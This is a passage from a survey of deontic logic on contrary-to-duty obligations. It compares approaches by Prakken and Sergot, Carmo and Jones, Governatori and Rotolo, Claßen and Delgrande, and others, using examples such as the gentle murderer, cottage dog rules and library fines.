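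Prakken and Sergot again keep closure rather than respond by giving it up, so a ban on dogs still implies a ban on poodles. They use closure to work out what is obligatory, but let only explicit obligations determine how good the non-ideal worlds are.

If the authorities state only rules 1 and 2, a world with a poodle and a world with a terrier break the same general rule, and rule 2 makes the poodle world better. There still ought to be no poodle, because the best worlds contain no dogs, but this implied obligation doesn't affect the ranking. If they also state rule 3, the poodle world breaks two general rules and the terrier world only one, so the terrier world would have to rank higher, which contradicts rule 2.

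Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, get a similar effect by restricting the order of inferences. A reasoner must first apply the stated obligations to more specific contexts, and only then derive weaker obligations from them. The reasoner can still infer a ban on killing gently from the ban on killing, but can no longer apply that weaker ban in the context where Smith kills. In the thesis, van der Torre had already described the system Prakken and Sergot were then preparing as very similar to this approach.

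A drawback of counting only explicit obligations is that a rule's wording matters even where its content stays the same. If the authorities replaced "no dogs" with separate bans on poodles, terriers and every other breed, the new list would forbid exactly the same things. But it would contain an explicit ban on poodles, so it would be inconsistent with "if there is a dog, it must be a poodle", while the original ban is not. A drafter who added "no poodles" for clarity would cause the same problem. Prakken and Sergot write that they avoided the distinction between explicit and implied obligations for as long as possible, but now find the evidence for it "irresistible".

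The distinction also makes their logic non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can cancel an earlier conclusion. They show this with three abstract obligations, but the cottage rules can also illustrate it. From the explicit rules "no dog" and "no sign", we can infer that an owner with a dog should still have no sign. Suppose the authorities add a general rule that there must be no dog without a sign. An owner with a dog now breaks one of the sign rules with or without a sign, and neither situation is better than the other. The earlier conclusion no longer follows, even though the ban on dogs already implied the added rule.

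This solution, unlike the non-monotonic ones Prakken and Sergot had rejected, keeps the ban on dogs in force throughout, so an owner with a dog still breaks it. The new premise changes only what else follows once there is a dog.

### Obligations that persist through time

Temporal logics face a similar problem in the case of the missed party and the unpaid taxes. They need a way to choose new ideal futures that preserves the duty to pay. Prakken and Sergot think the new ideal futures should resemble the old ones as closely as possible, and they require the same of the best worlds in a timeless context where someone has broken a rule.

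Prakken and Sergot compare the question of which rules still bind after a violation to the frame problem in artificial intelligence, the problem of specifying which facts stay the same when something changes. They also compare it to reasoning about exceptions. If birds fly and are small, but penguins don't fly, we want to conclude that Frank the penguin doesn't fly but is still small. Being an exception in one respect should not make Frank an exception in every other respect, just as missing a party should not release anyone from paying taxes.

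Prakken and Sergot claim that inheritance between contexts and persistence through time both require a way to tell which obligations a violation does not affect, but not that they are the same problem. They suggest that explicit obligations might make persistence easier to handle. A temporal logic would then need to track only the stated duties, such as the duty to pay taxes, and could derive their consequences again at each moment.

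Prakken and Sergot left this idea for later work, along with much of the logic of explicit obligations. They marked explicit obligations by hand with a special symbol, and did not explain how to identify them when the premises have a more complicated form. Their theorem about conflicts between contexts covers only obligations from the most general context, so it does not settle when a rule for one violation conflicts with a rule for a further violation within it. They expected the remaining details to be difficult, because researchers in non-monotonic reasoning had already struggled to formalise similar patterns.

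## Later solutions and their use in computer systems

In the early 1990s Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used a university library's regulations to ask when the specification of a computer system needs deontic logic. Under these regulations, borrowers must return books by the due date and must not have more books on loan than their allowance. The library will not issue books to anyone with an overdue book.

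A designer can make some of these rules impossible to break. If a student may borrow six books, the computer at the issue desk can block a seventh loan. The specification then needs no concept of obligation, because it can state that no student has more than six books.

The designer can't do the same for late returns without refusing to lend anything. A specification stating that borrowers always return books on time would contradict the library's records as soon as someone kept a book too long. The specification has to allow for overdue books and set out what happens next. The rule against lending to people with overdue books does this, since it applies only after someone has broken another rule.

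Only this kind of specification needs a logic of violation. That logic must also meet Prakken and Sergot's requirement that a violated duty stay in force, since otherwise the library would have no grounds for a fine.

### Actual and ideal obligations

José Carmo and Andrew Jones published their own system in the same 1997 volume as Prakken and Sergot's chapter. They divide unconditional obligations into ideal obligations, which take into account everything the agent could possibly do, and actual obligations, which consider only what the agent can still do once we treat its firm decisions as fixed.

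Suppose a cottage owner has a forbidden dog and has firmly decided to keep it. The owner could still give the dog away, so there is an ideal obligation to have no dog, which the owner violates. But given the decision, the dog will stay, so the actual obligation is to put up a warning sign. Prakken and Sergot's logic doesn't provide this unconditional duty. The later logic does, without bringing back the pragmatic oddity, because it never combines an ideal obligation with an actual one.

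Prakken and Sergot again see no reason to call only one of the two rules actual while the owner can still give the dog away. Carmo and Jones's account keeps the violated duty, and the authorities could still fine the owner for breaking it. But the account lets the owner change that duty from an actual one into an ideal one just by deciding not to comply.

Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, quotes a more sympathetic view from Jaap Hage, who reviewed the 1997 volume. Hage thought that reasoning about the ideal and reasoning about what to do in the real world were hard to reconcile in one logic, unless separate parts of it handled each, as in Carmo and Jones's system.

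The system's more serious trouble lies in its conditions on which obligations hold in which contexts. Carmo and Jones revised these conditions several times between 1997 and 2022. Kjos-Hanssen derives an absurd result from three conditions of the latest version:

- Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on what it amounts to within that context.
- If something is obligatory in each of two contexts, it is obligatory in the wider context that covers both.
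- If something is obligatory in a context, it stays obligatory in any narrower context where it is still possible.

Suppose James is taking an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C.

1. If the grade is A or B, it ought to be "A or C", because in that context "A or C" just means A.
2. If the grade is C or D, it ought to be "A or C", because in that context "A or C" just means C.
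3. By the second condition, if the grade is anything from A to D, it ought to be "A or C".
4. By the third condition, this still holds if the grade is B, C or D, since a C is still possible.
5. In that context "A or C" just means C. So if James can't get an A, he ought to get a C, even though a B would be better.

The fourth step is a form of down inheritance. Prakken and Sergot's principle Down would block it, because Down also requires that the obligation could be broken outside the narrower context. Here the only grade outside that context is an A, which satisfies the obligation "A or C". Their later ordering of worlds also blocks the step, since B is the best grade left.

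The original 1997 conditions have worse consequences. Kjos-Hanssen proves that four of the five imply that once someone breaks a duty, anything compatible with the breach becomes obligatory. For example, if Smith kills, he has a duty to kill gently and another to kill brutally. The remaining condition combines these into a duty to do both, but the system does not allow impossible duties. All five conditions can therefore hold only if there is exactly one way to break a duty.

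Kjos-Hanssen uses this to classify every finite model of the 1997 conditions. Some models have no obligations, and in others only what is bound to happen is obligatory. Every remaining model has a single forbidden world, and the only real obligation is to avoid it. None of them can represent the gentle murderer example, which requires at least two ways of killing. The proof assistant Lean has verified these results.

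### Chaining a duty to its remedies

Another approach treats a duty and its remedies as a single rule. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Gentzen System for Reasoning with Contrary-To-Duty Obligations*, introduce an operator ⊗ for this. A ⊗ B means that A is obligatory and B is the reparation if someone violates A. A chain can have several steps. For example, a library could have the rule "return the book on time ⊗ pay a fine ⊗ lose your borrowing rights". Each duty after the first arises only when the borrower has violated all the duties before it.

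The logic derives the chain A ⊗ C from "A is obligatory" and "if A is violated, C is obligatory". The chain contains everything in the two rules, so the system can discard them.

Governatori and Rotolo describe a contrary-to-duty obligation as a special kind of exception, meaning that a person who pays the fine has complied with the rule in a second, less ideal way. Although this sounds like the view that Prakken and Sergot rejected, Governatori and Rotolo agree with them that a violated norm stays in force, and find it odd to say that violating an obligation cancels it.

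That description fits library fines better than the holiday cottage example. Under the chain "no fence ⊗ white fence", painting the fence white makes up for having it, but the authorities in that example still fine the owner. A second chain, "no fence ⊗ pay a fine", would solve this, because the system allows several reparations for the same violation and requires all of them.

The two approaches also differ when reparations conflict. If one rule requires an apology for breaking a promise and another forbids the apology, the two rules contradict each other in Prakken and Sergot's logic because they belong to the same context. Governatori and Rotolo reason that each rule makes the other meaningless as a reparation, and in their logic one can derive the duty to keep the promise with no reparation attached.

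### When two duties may be joined

Governatori and Rotolo (2019), in *A Computational Model for Pragmatic Oddity*, use the same operator to deal with the promise example. They find it odd for a person to have a combined duty to keep a promise and apologise for breaking it, because nobody could comply with it. They see nothing odd in a person having both as separate duties.

A logic could avoid this by never combining obligations, but Governatori and Rotolo prefer a milder restriction that Parent and van der Torre had proposed. Two obligations may be combined only if neither depends on violating the other. Governatori and Rotolo test for dependence by checking the order of the lines in a proof. No line before either obligation may state that the other has been violated.

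In the promise example, the rule is "keep your promise ⊗ apologise", and the proof runs as follows:

1. You have not kept your promise. This is a fact.
2. You ought to keep your promise. This is the first duty in the chain.
3. You ought to apologise. This follows from the chain and lines 1 and 2.

The next line cannot be "you ought to keep your promise and apologise", because the violation in line 1 comes before the duty to apologise in line 3. Reordering the proof doesn't help, since the chain yields the duty to apologise only after the violation appears. Lines 2 and 3 both hold, so the violated duty remains in force.

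The test also works when the dependence is indirect. If breaking a promise makes you unreliable, and unreliable people ought to apologise, the violation still has to come before the duty to apologise in the proof. But the test allows a combination when the second duty has an independent source. Suppose you ought to send your friend flowers if you break your promise, but you ought to send them anyway because it is your friend's birthday. A proof can then derive the duty to send flowers from the birthday, before the broken promise appears, and combine it with the duty to keep the promise.

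This solution has a drawback that Prakken and Sergot did not want to accept. In Governatori and Rotolo's logic, every individual obligation must be either a given fact or the conclusion of a rule about obligations. A ban on killing therefore implies a ban on strangling only if someone writes a separate rule, whereas under closure no such rule is needed.

### Planning after a breach

A system that acts also has to choose what to do after something has gone wrong. Claßen and Delgrande, in *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, give the example of a household robot that ought not to touch an antique vase but ought to move it gently if it has to move it. They work out the details for the gentle murderer example, which has the same structure.

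Their method ranks each action by how far it falls short of the rules. Actions that obey every rule get rank 0. It then sets aside every rule whose condition an agent can meet without breaking any rule, and gives rank 1 to the other actions that obey the remaining rules. It repeats this until no more rules drop out. For Smith, not murdering has rank 0. The only remaining rule is the one about murdering gently, so a gentle murder has rank 1 and any other murder has rank 2.

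The ranks add up over time, and a lower total is better. If Smith commits a gentle murder, his total is 1, and nothing he does later can reduce it. Every future open to him includes that 1, so their totals differ only by what he does from then on. A second murder would raise the total again, so the ban on murder still guides him after he has broken it.

Claßen and Delgrande prove that, for a restricted class of rules, they can translate this total into an ordinary numerical quantity in the agent's description of the world. A standard planning program can then minimise that quantity without special reasoning about obligations.

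The method is less successful at keeping other duties in force. In their version of Chisholm's example, Jones ought to tell his neighbours just before he helps them.

| What Jones does | Rank |
|---|---|
| Tells them, then helps | 0 |
| Doesn't tell them, then helps | 1 |
| Doesn't tell them and doesn't help | 1 |
| Tells them, then doesn't help | 2 |

Once Jones has failed to tell his neighbours, helping them does not improve his rank. The only rule that still counts at rank 1 is the one against telling them if he isn't going. Prakken and Sergot wanted people who break one rule to remain bound by the others, but here failing to tell the neighbours removes Jones's incentive to help them.

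The ranking also does not distinguish exceptions from violations. Claßen and Delgrande consider the rules that one ought not to eat with one's hands, but ought to when eating pizza. Eating pizza by hand gets rank 1, which implies that one generally ought not to eat pizza. They explain that they borrowed the ranking method from reasoning about what is normal, where an exceptional case is less normal.

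In a follow-up paper, *Towards a Temporal Account of Contrary-to-Duty Constraints over Complex Actions*, Claßen and Delgrande remove the requirement that Jones help immediately after telling his neighbours. He can now intend to help within a fixed number of steps. They also compare their method with earlier work by Meyer and colleagues, which attaches a separate violation marker to each rule. There the designer has to decide which combinations of violations are worse than others, and their number grows exponentially with the number of rules. Claßen and Delgrande's ranking is automatic, but it only compares courses of action Jones might take, so it can't express Chisholm's fourth sentence, that Jones does not in fact go.

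### Two systems from 2025

*Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* uses answer-set programming, in which a programmer writes rules and constraints and a solver finds the possible worlds that satisfy them. Each obligation becomes a constraint that eliminates any world where someone breaks the obligation. To allow for violations, the programmer adds a condition that switches the constraint off. In the example of the dog and the warning sign, the program bans dogs unless there is a dog. When there is one, the ban is off, and the solver finds a world with a dog and a sign.

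The programs run on an existing solver, and the paper proves that the representation satisfies the axioms of standard deontic logic. But the representation doesn't meet Prakken and Sergot's demand, because it drops obligations that have been violated. The rule against eating with your fingers, which has an exception for asparagus, gets the same encoding as the ban on dogs, so the encoding doesn't distinguish the dog owner, who has done wrong, from the asparagus eater, who hasn't.

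Obligations without such a condition cannot be violated. In the program for the gentle murderer, Smith cannot kill without killing gently. A longer example concerns a borrowed car due back by noon. If the borrower is sick, the program allows a late return and records the failure. If the borrower is late for no listed reason, no possible world satisfies the program. Applied to the library example, this approach would rule out unexcused late returns, when it should specify what follows from them.

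*A logic for default deontic reasoning* attaches to each rule a record of the conditions for using it. The paper proves that the resulting calculus derives an obligation exactly when it belongs to at least one maximal set of conclusions that the norms consistently support.

Its version of Chisholm's example concerns a manager who ought to review a budget, and who ought not to submit it for approval if she hasn't reviewed it. To prevent a conflict, the calculus requires every obligation to be consistent with the known facts. If we assume that the manager has not reviewed the budget, we can infer that she ought not to submit it, but not that she ought to review it. We can infer that duty only when we assume no facts. In Prakken and Sergot's logic, by contrast, the duty can hold even while she is violating it.

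The same framework can keep a violated duty in force if its rules omit the consistency requirement. In another example, drivers ought not to double-park, and a driver who double-parks when it is forbidden ought to pay a fine. The fine depends on both the act and the ban, and the calculus derives it because the ban doesn't have to be consistent with the facts. If the designer added the requirement that solves the manager's case, double-parking would block the ban, and the driver would no longer owe the fine.
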